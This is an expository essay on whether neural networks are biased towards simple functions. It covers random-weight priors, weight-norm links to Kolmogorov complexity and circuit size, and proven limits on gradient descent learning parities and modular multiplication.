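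K̃ here is Lempel-Ziv complexity. The function's 128 outputs are written as a string, with the inputs in numerical order. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. The score is the number of words times log₂ 128, which is 7, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A constant function gets a score of 7 by definition. The function that copies the last input bit gives 010101…, which has three words (0, 1 and all the rest), so its score is 21. Random strings mostly score well above 100. All the functions with high probability had low scores.

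This result fits the bound, but it does not show that description length is what matters. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probability also correlates with the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and with two measures based on sensitivity. All these measures correlate with one another across the sampled functions, so a network biased only towards low sensitivity could produce much the same plot. They did rule out the explanation that networks merely favour functions that nearly always give the same answer. Among target functions with exactly as many ones as zeros, the network still made more errors on those with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity, but also on those that scored higher on a sensitivity-based measure.

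With seven input bits, a program also has little room to be shorter than the function's truth table. The table is 128 bits long, the same as 16 characters of Python, so it is shorter than the program for most rules that take a line of code. With 30 input bits, the table is far longer than the program, but there are too many functions to list and count.

Valle Pérez and colleagues used another measure for a larger, four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. This measure, the critical sample ratio, is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. Again, labellings with low values were more probable. But the ratio measures the density of boundaries between classes, so it is closer to sensitivity than to program length.

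### From random weights to trained networks

Nobody uses a network with random weights, so the argument needs a link to training. Suppose that, instead of training, we drew random weights until the network happened to fit the training set S. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits S would be

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule with the random network as the prior. Functions that fit equally well keep the same relative odds that they had before the data, so any bias in the random network carries over.

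Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-bit network many times on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves ten answers open and so 1,024 possible functions. They compared how often training reached each function with its probability from Bayes' rule, which they computed with an approximation for very wide networks. The correlation was significantly worse when they assumed a smaller scale for the random weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) made a broader comparison and found that the two sets of probabilities roughly agree for many datasets and architectures, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*.

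Joar Skalse, who worked on that comparison, explains the agreement in terms of volume in the forum essay *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* (2020). Each function corresponds to a region in the space of all weights, and P(f) measures the size of that region. If some regions are many orders of magnitude larger than others, a search is much more likely to end in a large one, even if it doesn't sample the space evenly.

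However, gradient descent can also get stuck and never reach a region, whereas drawing random weights would eventually fit any training set that the network can fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training examples of some Boolean functions, even after many thousands of steps. They switched to a variant that more often picks the examples the network currently gets wrong, which succeeded in almost all cases. The agreement with Bayes' rule is therefore evidence about which function a successful run finds, not about which functions gradient descent can learn.

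Language models show a related preference. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases…*, measured the complexity of number sequences by the size of the smallest formula that generates them. They found that trained models assign higher probability to sequences with smaller formulas. This preference could come from the training data, since simple sequences are common in human text. But they found that language models with random weights, which have not been trained on any data, also tend to produce low-complexity sequences.

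### Larger starting weights weaken the bias

If networks predict well because they are biased towards low complexity, weakening the bias should make their predictions worse. Mingard and colleagues tested this with another seven-bit network, which had ten layers of 40 units. They used tanh, an S-shaped function, because large random weights in a tanh network make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime.

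They compared networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 or 8. They trained both on 64 of the 128 inputs with the same variant of SGD and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with small starting weights made far fewer errors. It typically found a function simpler than the target, while the network with large starting weights typically found a more complex one. On very complex targets, both did poorly. For comparison, they picked functions at random from the 2^64 that fit the training data, and these did no better than chance on any target.

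The large weights did not remove the bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this was not enough to outweigh the scarcity of simple functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K.

A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the bias matters. Let the target have complexity 20, and compare it with the roughly 2^128 functions of complexity near 128. About 2^64 of these fit the 64 training examples.

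With weights of 2^(−K), the complex functions have a total weight of about 1 before training and 2^(−64) after it. The target has a weight of 2^(−20), so it outweighs them by a factor of 2^44. With weights of 2^(−K/2), the complex functions have a total weight of 2^64 before training and about 1 after it. The target has a weight of only 2^(−10), so together they outweigh it by a factor of about a thousand, even though it is far more probable than any single complex function.

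In the network with small weights, the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly constant. This would happen if each function of complexity K had a probability of about 2^(−K), which would cancel the growth in the number of functions as K increases. Mingard and colleagues regard this match with the coding theorem as a main reason for the success of deep networks. They also predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found, by multiplying the random network's probability at each level of complexity by how well functions at that level fit the data.

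Errors also rose with larger starting weights or more layers on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The MNIST experiments again used the critical sample ratio to measure complexity. So the image experiments support a bias towards sparse class boundaries more directly than a bias towards short programs.

The experiment also shows that the bias depends on the scale of the weights in tanh networks but barely at all in ReLU networks, so it is not a general property of neural networks. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from random networks with many more designs. It attributes the usual simplicity bias to specific components, such as ReLUs, and shows that other designs can favour more complex functions.

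Teney and colleagues followed this up in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), where they used an outer training process to learn the activation function. For image tasks, the result was close to a ReLU. For several other kinds of task, including tabular data and modular arithmetic, networks with the learned activation functions favoured more complex solutions and predicted better. If learning a causal mechanism belongs to the second group, the standard bias may make networks less likely to find it.

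### Short functions that random weights rarely produce

The coding theorem gives both upper and lower limits on P(x), but the bound for networks gives only an upper limit. A function that random weights often produce must therefore have a short description, but other simple functions may still be very improbable. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats a large number of simple but improbable outputs as a typical sign of maps that obey the bound.

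Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, worked out when an output's probability falls far below the bound. Suppose x has a short description but only a few inputs lead to it. Then each of those inputs also has a short description, because we can specify it by describing x, listing the inputs that lead to x, and giving its position in the list. Such inputs are rare, since most inputs have no short description. Up to a constant factor, all outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below the bound have a total probability of at most 2^(−Δ+1), which is about 0.2% for Δ = 10.

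So a random draw will seldom land on a function far below the bound. But this limits only the combined probability of such functions, and any particular function with a short description can be one of them. In an example from Dingle and colleagues, two folded shapes of 15-letter RNA strands are both symmetric and have the same complexity, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The less probable shape needs several isolated bonds, which RNA rarely forms. They describe such outputs as simple patterns that the map is bad at generating.

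Feed-forward networks are bad at generating repetition. A program can store a procedure once and run it many times in a loop. A feed-forward network passes its input through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights, so it needs a new copy of the procedure for every repetition. Suppose one step takes 50 bits to specify and the rule applies it 20 times. The program needs about 50 bits plus a few for the loop. The network needs 20 layers that each happen to contain the step, which takes 1,000 bits, so random weights hit on this solution with a probability of about 2^(−1000). (The network may have an easier way to compute the same function, in which case the true probability is higher.)

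The objection is weaker for architectures that reuse weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, a convolutional network applies them at every position, and a language model runs all its layers again for each token it generates. The objection applies most clearly to a plain network that has to compute the result of many steps in one pass. Many causal mechanisms consist of a short rule applied repeatedly, as with a law of motion.

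Skalse's volume argument doesn't answer this objection, because it takes the volumes as given. A function has a large volume if it leaves most of the weights free to vary. The number of bits needed to pin down the rest is a kind of description length, but in the network's own code, where each copy of a repeated step costs extra. (Some theorems do tie the size of a network's weights to program length, but the size of the weights is a different quantity from the volume.)

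### What Lempel-Ziv complexity misses

Lempel-Ziv complexity only detects regularities that appear as repeated stretches. A pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output is designed to look random, so the output gets a high score despite its low K. Dingle and colleagues therefore restrict their bound to maps that don't produce many such outputs.

For networks, using Lempel-Ziv complexity in place of K can hide cases that would count against the claim. If a function has a short program but irregular outputs, and random weights almost never produce it, then it is improbable despite its low K, but Lempel-Ziv complexity rates it as complex, so its low probability looks like what the bound predicts. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that no function in their sample had both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv score, and take this as some evidence that networks don't often produce pseudorandom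 functions. That supports their use of the measure, but it also means that random networks almost never compute functions with short programs and irregular outputs.

The measure can also make networks look worse than they are. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network still predicted better than chance on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv scores, though not on truly random functions. They suggest that its bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv. But they generated these targets by giving the same network random weights. Such functions are more likely than average under the network's own prior, so it could predict them well without any general ability to detect short programs.

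### Short in which language?

A sceptic could say that the question is empty, because every learner prefers whatever is short in some language. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend the universal prior in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but they accept much of this. They add that even a universal prior can take arbitrary values on strings of any fixed length, for a suitable choice of language. A table of 128 answers has a fixed length, so for any network with seven-bit inputs there is a universal language in which the functions it favours have the shortest descriptions.

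One example is a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits equally well and gives f(0) = 9. Both functions belong to families of 361 members, so family size doesn't favour either. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help by itself, because a learner needs some bias to apply lessons from old problems to new ones. A general rule such as "prefer polynomials of low degree" also fails badly on some functions, such as the one that rounds x down to a multiple of ten.

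Ebtekar and colleagues answer that a learner should measure length in a language with access to all the information the learner already has. The words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole play to someone who knows it, while others need the full text. They prove that another predictor can do better than the universal learner that uses this language only to the extent that the predictor's code contains additional information about the data. On this view, simplicity is not absolute, but there is a best language for measuring it given what a learner knows.

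Sterkenburg's point that no computable learner is sure to succeed on all computable patterns still applies. Its proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence that defeats it by running the method at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The method never settles on the right predictions, even though a program can generate the sequence.

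A network and its training code, with a fixed random seed, are a computable method for predicting the next bit of a sequence. A short program can generate a sequence that this method always gets wrong, by running the training code and outputting the opposite of each predicted bit. However long the sequence is, its description is not much longer than the training code.

The question about networks is still meaningful, because we can fix an ordinary programming language before looking at what they learn. The choice between universal languages also can't account for the whole difference between program length and what networks find simple. Description lengths in two such languages differ by at most a constant, however large the problem, but a feed-forward network's weights are not a universal language, and the difference can grow without limit. For example, a ten-character program computes parity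 for inputs of every length, but the theorem on random transformers implies that a random transformer has probability zero of doing so.

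## Can a small weight norm stand in for a short program?

Besides random weights, another possible link between networks and program length is the size of the weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours solutions with a small norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. If the functions with short programs were the ones that networks with small weights can compute, weight decay would push training towards short programs. For one kind of network, weight norm and program length do match in the limit.

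### Program length in a looped transformer

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies a looped transformer that applies the same block of weights repeatedly and adds one blank position to its context at every step, so its working memory can grow without limit. Each weight is a whole multiple of a fixed precision δ, up to some maximum size. The norm is the sum of |w|^p over all weights, for any fixed p ≥ 1. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay keeps small.

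Let N(f) be the smallest norm of any such network that computes f, divided by δ^p, so that a weight of size δ counts as 1. Musat proves that

N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

To show that N(f) can't be much smaller than this, Musat turns the network into a program. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the norm, so a network of norm N has at most N of them. Deleting every neuron with no non-zero incoming weight leaves at most about N neurons. The program then lists the non-zero weights in each weight matrix, row by row. Each weight's position in its row takes about log₂ N bits, while the values and the number of entries per row add only a few bits per weight. A fixed set of instructions runs the network from this list, so K(f) is at most about N log₂ N. If K(f) is a million bits, N has to be around 50,000 or more.

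To show that N(f) need not be much larger, Musat turns a program into a network and stores the program's bits in the choice of which weights are non-zero. Storing each bit in its own weight would take about K(f) weights, which is too many. A single non-zero weight in a table of 1,024 cells can be in any of them, so its position carries 10 bits. With k non-zero weights in a table of b × b cells, there are at least (b²/k)^k arrangements, which gives at least log₂(b²/k) bits per weight. For a program of n bits, Musat sets b to about n/(log₂ n)², and the number of bits per weight then approaches log₂ n as n grows.

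The network reads the table one cell per loop, using one counter for the row and another for the column. This takes about 11b further weights, which are negligible compared with k when n is very large. Another group of weights, the same for every program, then simulates a universal Turing machine that runs the program.

With the table size in the proof, the number of non-zero weights approaches K/log₂ K only for very long programs. For a program of 2^20 bits (about a million), each non-zero weight encodes only 2.7 bits instead of 20, so the table needs about 390,000 non-zero weights, while the formula gives 52,000. A better table size would narrow the gap, but the theorem gives no useful estimate for a function like parity, with a program of 80 bits.

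Looping is necessary because a program can run longer on longer inputs, which a network of fixed depth can't do. Fixed precision is necessary because the digits of a single weight between 0 and 1 could otherwise encode an entire program, and the norm would be small no matter how large K(f) was.

### What this implies for weight decay

Suppose we train such a network by minimising the number of bits needed to encode the data given f, plus a penalty c · N(f). Two-part MDL with an ideal code would use K(f) as the penalty instead. Since N(f) is about K(f)/log₂ K(f), the two penalties nearly agree when c is close to log₂ K(f). Let B be the length of the shortest two-part description. Musat proves that if c = log₂ B, the network with the lowest penalised loss gives a description whose length, divided by B, approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex, though the network need not compute the same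 function as the ideal learner.

Nobody knows B in advance, but the penalty depends only on its logarithm. If B is a million and we guess a billion, c is about 30 instead of 20.

Musat also derives a bound on the error rate that doesn't depend on the size of the network. With δ = 1, describing a network of norm 1,000 takes at least about 10,000 bits. If the network fits all its training examples, the bound is roughly that number divided by the number of examples. With a million examples, the bound would be about 1% plus smaller terms that include an unspecified constant.

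These results concern the global optimum, the best network over all weights and sizes. Musat states that they leave out training dynamics, so they don't show that gradient descent with weight decay comes near this optimum. They also cover only looped networks that can simulate any Turing machine.

Even if the minimum norm matches K, random weights need not reproduce the universal prior. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with a norm below any fixed value goes to zero. If that number stays finite, the network almost never produces any output, because output requires a neuron with both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. With 100 non-zero weights expected among a million, the chance that the network ever outputs a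 symbol or halts is at most 2%. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a sensible prior over programs. The positive results for random networks concern architectures without loops.

### Circuits instead of programs

A network that doesn't loop is naturally compared to a circuit, which is a set of AND, OR and NOT gates that the input passes through once. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and a step that a program repeats 20 times needs a separate set of gates for each repetition.

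*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates circuit size to a norm on ResNets, networks where each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. The inputs and outputs are real numbers, so a circuit can only approximate a function f. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates needed for an error of at most ε. If C(f, ε) grows as ε^(−γ) when ε shrinks, a larger γ means f is harder to approximate.

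Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is a hard search problem. Jacot shows that the problem has a convenient structure when γ is above 2, because the average of many functions is then no harder to compute than the individual functions, up to a constant that doesn't depend on how many there are. The average can be computed from a sample of the functions, using crude circuits for most of the sample and accurate corrections for only a few, so it doesn't require a circuit for every function. When γ is above 2, the most accurate corrections account for most of the circuit's size, and their total size is still of order ε^(−γ).

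This property, called convexity, often makes optimisation easier because there are no separate valleys to get stuck in. Jacot's complexity measure has it in the space of functions, but gradient descent moves through the space of weights, where the measure is generally not convex.

The norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, counting a weight more if it has a larger effect on the output. A network with norm R can be pruned to about R²/ε² connections without changing its output by more than about ε, and the pruned network converts into a circuit of similar size. Conversely, Jacot converts a circuit into a ResNet by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign.

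Turning a circuit into a ResNet and back squares the number of gates in the worst case, so minimising the norm might produce a circuit with a million gates when a thousand would be enough. Jacot suspects this happens only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular.

The norm also depends on smoothness. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a very small circuit, but its norm is infinite because a ResNet needs ever larger weights to approximate the jump more closely. So even at its minimum, this norm favours smooth functions over abrupt ones with equally small circuits. A causal mechanism with a sharp threshold, such as a switch, would be at a disadvantage.

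### Formulas instead of circuits

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact correspondence for a much simpler class, two-layer networks with discrete weights. The details are in Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025).

Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. A hidden unit is on only if every input with weight 1 is on and every input with weight −1 is off, so it computes an AND of some inputs and negated inputs. The second layer computes the OR of the hidden units. The network is therefore a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs, such as

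(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂).

Each appearance of a variable is called a literal, so this formula has four. Each literal corresponds to one non-zero weight in the first layer, so the smallest first-layer norm for a function equals the length of the shortest DNF formula for the function or its negation.

DNF length can be very different from K. In a DNF formula for parity, every AND must include every bit, because flipping an omitted bit would change the parity but not the AND's output. For 30 bits, each of the 2^29 inputs with an odd number of ones needs its own AND of 30 literals, for a total of about 16 billion literals. A circuit can compute the same function with 116 gates, by chaining 29 two-bit parity circuits of four gates each.

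| Network class | What the minimum norm tracks | Parity of 30 bits on that scale |
|---|---|---|
| looped transformer with fixed precision (Musat) | K/log₂ K, in the limit of large K | K of about 80 bits |
| ResNet (Jacot) | circuit size, up to squaring, mixed with smoothness | about 116 gates |
| two-layer network with weights −1, 0 and 1 (Mingard) | length of the shortest DNF formula, exactly | 16 billion literals |

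Only the looped network has a norm that tracks K. A norm that tracks circuit size penalises a law of motion for every time step the network has to compute. Jacot accepts this limitation, and says that small circuits do worse than short programs roughly on tasks where the running time is much longer than the description.

Minimising the wrong measure can lead to a wrong answer even with perfect optimisation. Suppose we know the parity of seven bits for 127 of the 128 inputs and want the last one. The shortest DNF for parity has 7 × 64 = 448 literals. If the true answer for the missing input is 1, dropping its AND saves seven literals. If the true answer is 0, all seven inputs that differ from the missing input by one bit have the answer 1, and each of their ANDs can drop the literal that excludes it, which also saves seven literals. Either way, a formula that gets the missing input wrong has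 441 literals, so the learner with the smallest norm always gets it wrong, while a learner that preferred short programs would get it right.

Mingard trained these discrete networks on seven-bit functions using a random search that accepts or rejects small changes to the weights. Without a penalty on the norm, the search learned the parity of up to four bits but never did better than chance on the parity of six or seven, where more data made the predictions worse. With the penalty, the network trained on the parity of four bits learned the shortest formula for that function, which has eight ANDs. So minimising the norm can work as intended when the target is short by the measure that the norm tracks.

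### Finding the minimum

Gradient descent sometimes reaches compact solutions too. In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) trained two-layer networks on DNF formulas where each variable appears at most once. Training converged to networks whose neurons lined up with the ANDs in the formula, although many other networks also fitted the data perfectly. But such formulas are short by every measure discussed here.

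A harder test is to train a network directly on an objective that approximates K. For this purpose, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a family of codes for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They prove that, as the transformer's depth and context grow, the length of the shortest description under these codes comes within a constant of that of the ideal two-part description, whose model part has length K(f).

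Their construction puts a program into a set of extra input tokens and uses the remaining weights as an interpreter that runs it. The interpreter needs more layers for longer computations, but the code length depends only on the program. Repeated steps therefore don't add to the code length, even though the transformer doesn't loop.

That code gives zero probability to any weights outside the construction, so gradient descent could not use it. Shaw and colleagues therefore derived a differentiable objective with the same guarantee. Its prior over the weights is a mixture of bell curves that can adapt to them, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits to describe.

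To test the objective, they set a network's weights by hand to solve an algorithmic task. The objective correctly favoured this solution, which had low complexity and generalised well. Standard optimisers failed to find such solutions from random starting weights, so the search was at fault rather than the objective.

Parity is another such case. Suitable networks can compute it with few weights, so a theorem about the smallest norm can't explain why ordinary training fails on it.

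### Many weight settings for one function

K(f) and the minimum norm are properties of a function, but a network in training always has particular weights. Many weight settings can compute the same function, and they differ in ways that affect learning.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures one such difference for a Bayesian learner with a prior over the weights. Around any weight setting with the lowest possible expected loss, there is a region where the loss is higher by less than ε. For small ε, the prior probability of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

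After n examples, the learner can't reliably distinguish weights whose expected losses differ by less than about 1/n. The region of weights it can't distinguish from the best ones has probability about n^(−λ), which adds λ log₂ n bits to the learner's total loss. If each of d weights has a separate effect on the function, λ = d/2. In neural networks, λ is often much smaller because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged.

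Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts w²(w − 1)x. The prediction is always zero at both w = 0 and w = 1, so the two weights give the same function, with the same K. Suppose zero is the right answer and x² averages 1. The expected squared error then stays below 10^(−8) for w within about 0.01 of 0, but only within about 0.0001 of 1. The learning coefficients are ¼ at w = 0 and ½ at w = 1. After 100 million examples, the complexity terms are about 6.6 and 13.3 bits, so under a uniform prior the Bayesian learner puts about a hundred times as much probability near w = 0 as near w = 1.

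A low learning coefficient implies that the function has a short approximate description once the architecture is known, for the same reason that functions common among random networks have one. But a function with a short description can still have a high learning coefficient, because a feed-forward network again needs separate weights for every copy of a repeated step.

Gradient descent depends on the particular weights even more directly, because it computes each update from them. Suppose a model predicts a · b · x and the correct answer is x. If a and b both start at 0, the model predicts zero everywhere, and changing either weight alone has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the weights never change. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, the model also predicts zero everywhere, but increasing b reduces the error, and gradient descent soon finds the solution. The starting function, the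 target and the smallest weight norm needed to compute the target are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to predict which run succeeds.

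## Which short programs can gradient descent not learn?

In the a · b · x example, the gradient was zero at one starting point. For some families of short programs, nearly every setting of the weights has a similar problem, because the gradient is almost the same whichever member of the family is the target. The standard example is a random parity, which is defined by a secret, randomly chosen subset of the d input bits. The label is +1 if the number of ones in the subset is even and −1 if it is odd. A program for this function needs d bits to list the subset, plus a line such as `sum(x[i] for i in s)%2`. For d = 30, the total is about 200 bits.

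### A gradient that barely depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a limit on how much the gradient can depend on the secret subset. Let h be the target, p_w(x) the output of a network with weights w, and E the average over all inputs. The squared loss is

F_h(w) = ½ E[(p_w(x) − h(x))²],

and its derivative with respect to a single weight w_j is

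∂F_h/∂w_j = E[p_w(x) g_j(x)] − E[h(x) g_j(x)], where g_j(x) = ∂p_w(x)/∂w_j.

The term E[p_w g_j] is the same for every target. Only E[h g_j], the correlation between the target and g_j, depends on h.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, which is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. If we treat functions as vectors, with E[h h′] as the inner product, the 2^d parities are therefore unit vectors at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, the squared correlations of g_j with all of them add up to at most E[g_j²], so their average is at most E[g_j²]/2^d. Adding up over the weights gives

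Var_h[∇F_h(w)] ≤ G²/2^d, where G² = Σ_j E[g_j²].

For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/2^15, or about G/33,000. For d = 100 it is about 10^(−15) G, far below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers of size G. In practice we also estimate the gradient from a sample of n examples, which adds an error of about G/√n. Reducing that error to G/2^(d/2) takes about 2^d examples, as many as there are inputs.

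The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help. For any given weights, a few targets can still have a large gradient, such as a parity that the network already nearly computes, but a randomly chosen target almost never does.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, which is more than enough to compute any parity of d bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance in a reasonable time.

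Bad local minima don't seem to be the reason gradient descent fails to learn some short programs. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an example with tree-shaped tensor networks, which can compute the parity of all n inputs with very few weights. No spurious local minimum of smallest norm blocks the way to the solution. But from one half-trained state, every downhill path has order at least n/2, which roughly means that the loss at first falls no faster than the (n/2)-th power of the distance moved.

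### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns's 1998 statistical-query model covers a wider class of learners. A statistical-query learner can only request the average of some function φ(x, y) of the input and label, which it receives with a small error, and never sees individual examples. Gradient descent with slightly inexact gradients fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples.

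Suppose φ lies between −1 and 1 and the error can be as large as 0.001. By the same Pythagoras argument, at most a million parities change the average by more than 0.001. For all the others, the learner may get the same answer, so it can't tell which of them is the target. With d = 100 there are about 10^30 parities, so ruling them out a million at a time takes about 10^24 queries. This difficulty is measured by the family's statistical-query dimension, which is roughly the largest number of functions in the family that are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

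Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, use a related measure called cross-predictability, which is the average squared correlation over the inputs between two functions drawn at random from the family. It is 1 if the family contains a single function and 2^(−d) for random parities, since two parities are uncorrelated unless they use the same subset of input bits.

Statistical-query dimension and cross-predictability can give different answers about how hard a family of functions is to learn. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, describe a family that contains all 2^n parities of n bits and about 2^(n²) functions that nearly always copy the first input bit. The parities make its statistical-query dimension huge, but a random member is almost certainly one of the easy functions, so its cross-predictability is close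 to 1. They prove that if the cross-predictability shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, gradient descent on the full data distribution, with a little noise in each step, can't beat chance within a polynomial number of steps.

Abbe and Sandon doubt that natural images cause this problem. What an image shows correlates with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. The output of a network with random weights probably already correlates somewhat with that pixel's colour, which gives gradient descent a signal to start from. Many causal mechanisms are probably closer to this case than to a random parity.

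### One fixed parity

None of these bounds covers the parity of all 30 bits, because it is one known function, which a learner could have built in, and not a random member of a large family. Ordinary networks still fail on such parities. Abbe and Sandon generated images of a 13 × 13 grid, coloured each square black with probability ½, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

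Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent fails even when the parity is fixed in advance rather than secret. Their theorem covers any fixed parity of a large enough set S of bits, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, normally distributed initial weights, and a little random noise added at each step. The number of steps gradient descent needs to make any noticeable progress grows exponentially with the size of S.

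The proof is about one hidden unit, a ReLU, which is on when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. The gradient of its weights depends on how well this on-off pattern correlates with the parity. Shoshani and Shamir show that when the weights point in a random direction and the threshold is zero, the squared correlation is on average below 6e^(−|S|/4). The gradients are then so small that the weights move mostly at random.

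The theorem applies only to the correlation loss, −E[p_w(x) h(x)], which is easier to analyse than the losses people normally use. Its constants are also so large that, with starting weights of standard deviation 1, it covers only parities of more than a thousand bits. It therefore explains the failures at 30 bits only by analogy.

The starting weights can determine whether gradient descent learns a target, even though they don't change the target or its shortest program. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that if each weight in the hidden layer starts at +1 or −1 at random, gradient descent learns the parity of all d bits in a polynomial number of steps. If the inputs are also written as ±1, the weighted sum in a hidden unit depends only on how many inputs have the same sign as their weights. This count also determines the parity, up to a sign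 that is fixed for each unit, so the output layer only has to combine enough of these units, on the order of d⁴ for ReLUs. The result still holds if noise of size about 1/d is added to the starting weights, but gradient descent again fails if the weights are drawn from a bell curve.

### Fast waves and modular multiplication

Takhanov and colleagues derived a similar bound for the sawtooth waves that their network failed to learn. Waves of different frequencies are only approximately uncorrelated, so the bound is weaker than for parities. If the frequency is a random whole number below A, the variance of the gradient is at most about 1/√A, up to logarithmic factors.

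They prove the same for multiplication modulo a prime p, the function that maps x to the remainder of ax after division by p, where a is secret. The variance is at most about 1/√p, and any method that works from approximate gradients needs substantially more than p^(1/6) steps to tell one value of a from another. For a 256-bit prime, p^(1/6) is about 7 trillion. Describing the function takes at most 512 bits for a and p, plus a very short line of code. Someone who knows the form of the rule can find a from just one example with x ≠ 0 by dividing the answer by x modulo p.

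Networks sometimes learn modular multiplication when the prime is small, such as 97. Takhanov and colleagues describe earlier work in which training made no useful progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. The sudden success did not occur with larger primes.

*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) proves limits on learning the Möbius function, which a program of a few lines can compute. The function is 0 for a whole number divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is +1 if the number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The limits apply to gradient descent with noisy gradients, which is a statistical-query method, but not to stochastic gradient descent with one example per step.

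### Hard for gradient descent or hard for every learner

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can easily learn a random parity. Each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, for the d unknown bits that mark which inputs belong to the subset. Solving these equations takes about d³ operations, or 27,000 for d = 30. At that size, 40 random examples are enough to find the subset about 999 times in 1,000. The examples contain all the necessary information, so gradient descent fails on parities because of the method itself.

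Wrong labels can make Gaussian elimination fail. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the subset comes from 1,000 bits. Gaussian elimination needs about 1,000 equations, and the chance that all of them are correct is about 10^(−46). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm learns noisy parities in subexponential time, which is faster than trying every subset but still impractical for large d. Researchers now assume that noisy parity is hard in order to prove other results. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026), for example, uses this assumption to derive limits for every efficient learner, whatever form its predictor takes.

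Pseudorandom functions, which Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in the 1980s, are hard for every efficient learner even without noise. A short secret key selects one function from a family. If standard cryptography is secure, no efficient method without the key can tell the function's outputs from coin flips, even if it can choose the inputs. In that case, no efficient learner can predict new outputs better than chance.

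A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key can be described by the key plus the program for the cipher, perhaps a few thousand bits. The ideal learner would make at most about that many mistakes, but trying every key would take up to 2^128 attempts. Pseudorandom functions are therefore evidence against using Kolmogorov complexity to predict what any practical learner can find, whereas noiseless parities and modular multiplication are evidence against it only for gradient descent.

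### Gradient descent as a general-purpose computer

In the opposite direction, Abbe and Sandon proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, then some network of reasonable size can learn it about as well by stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. The starting weights don't depend on which member of the family is the target.

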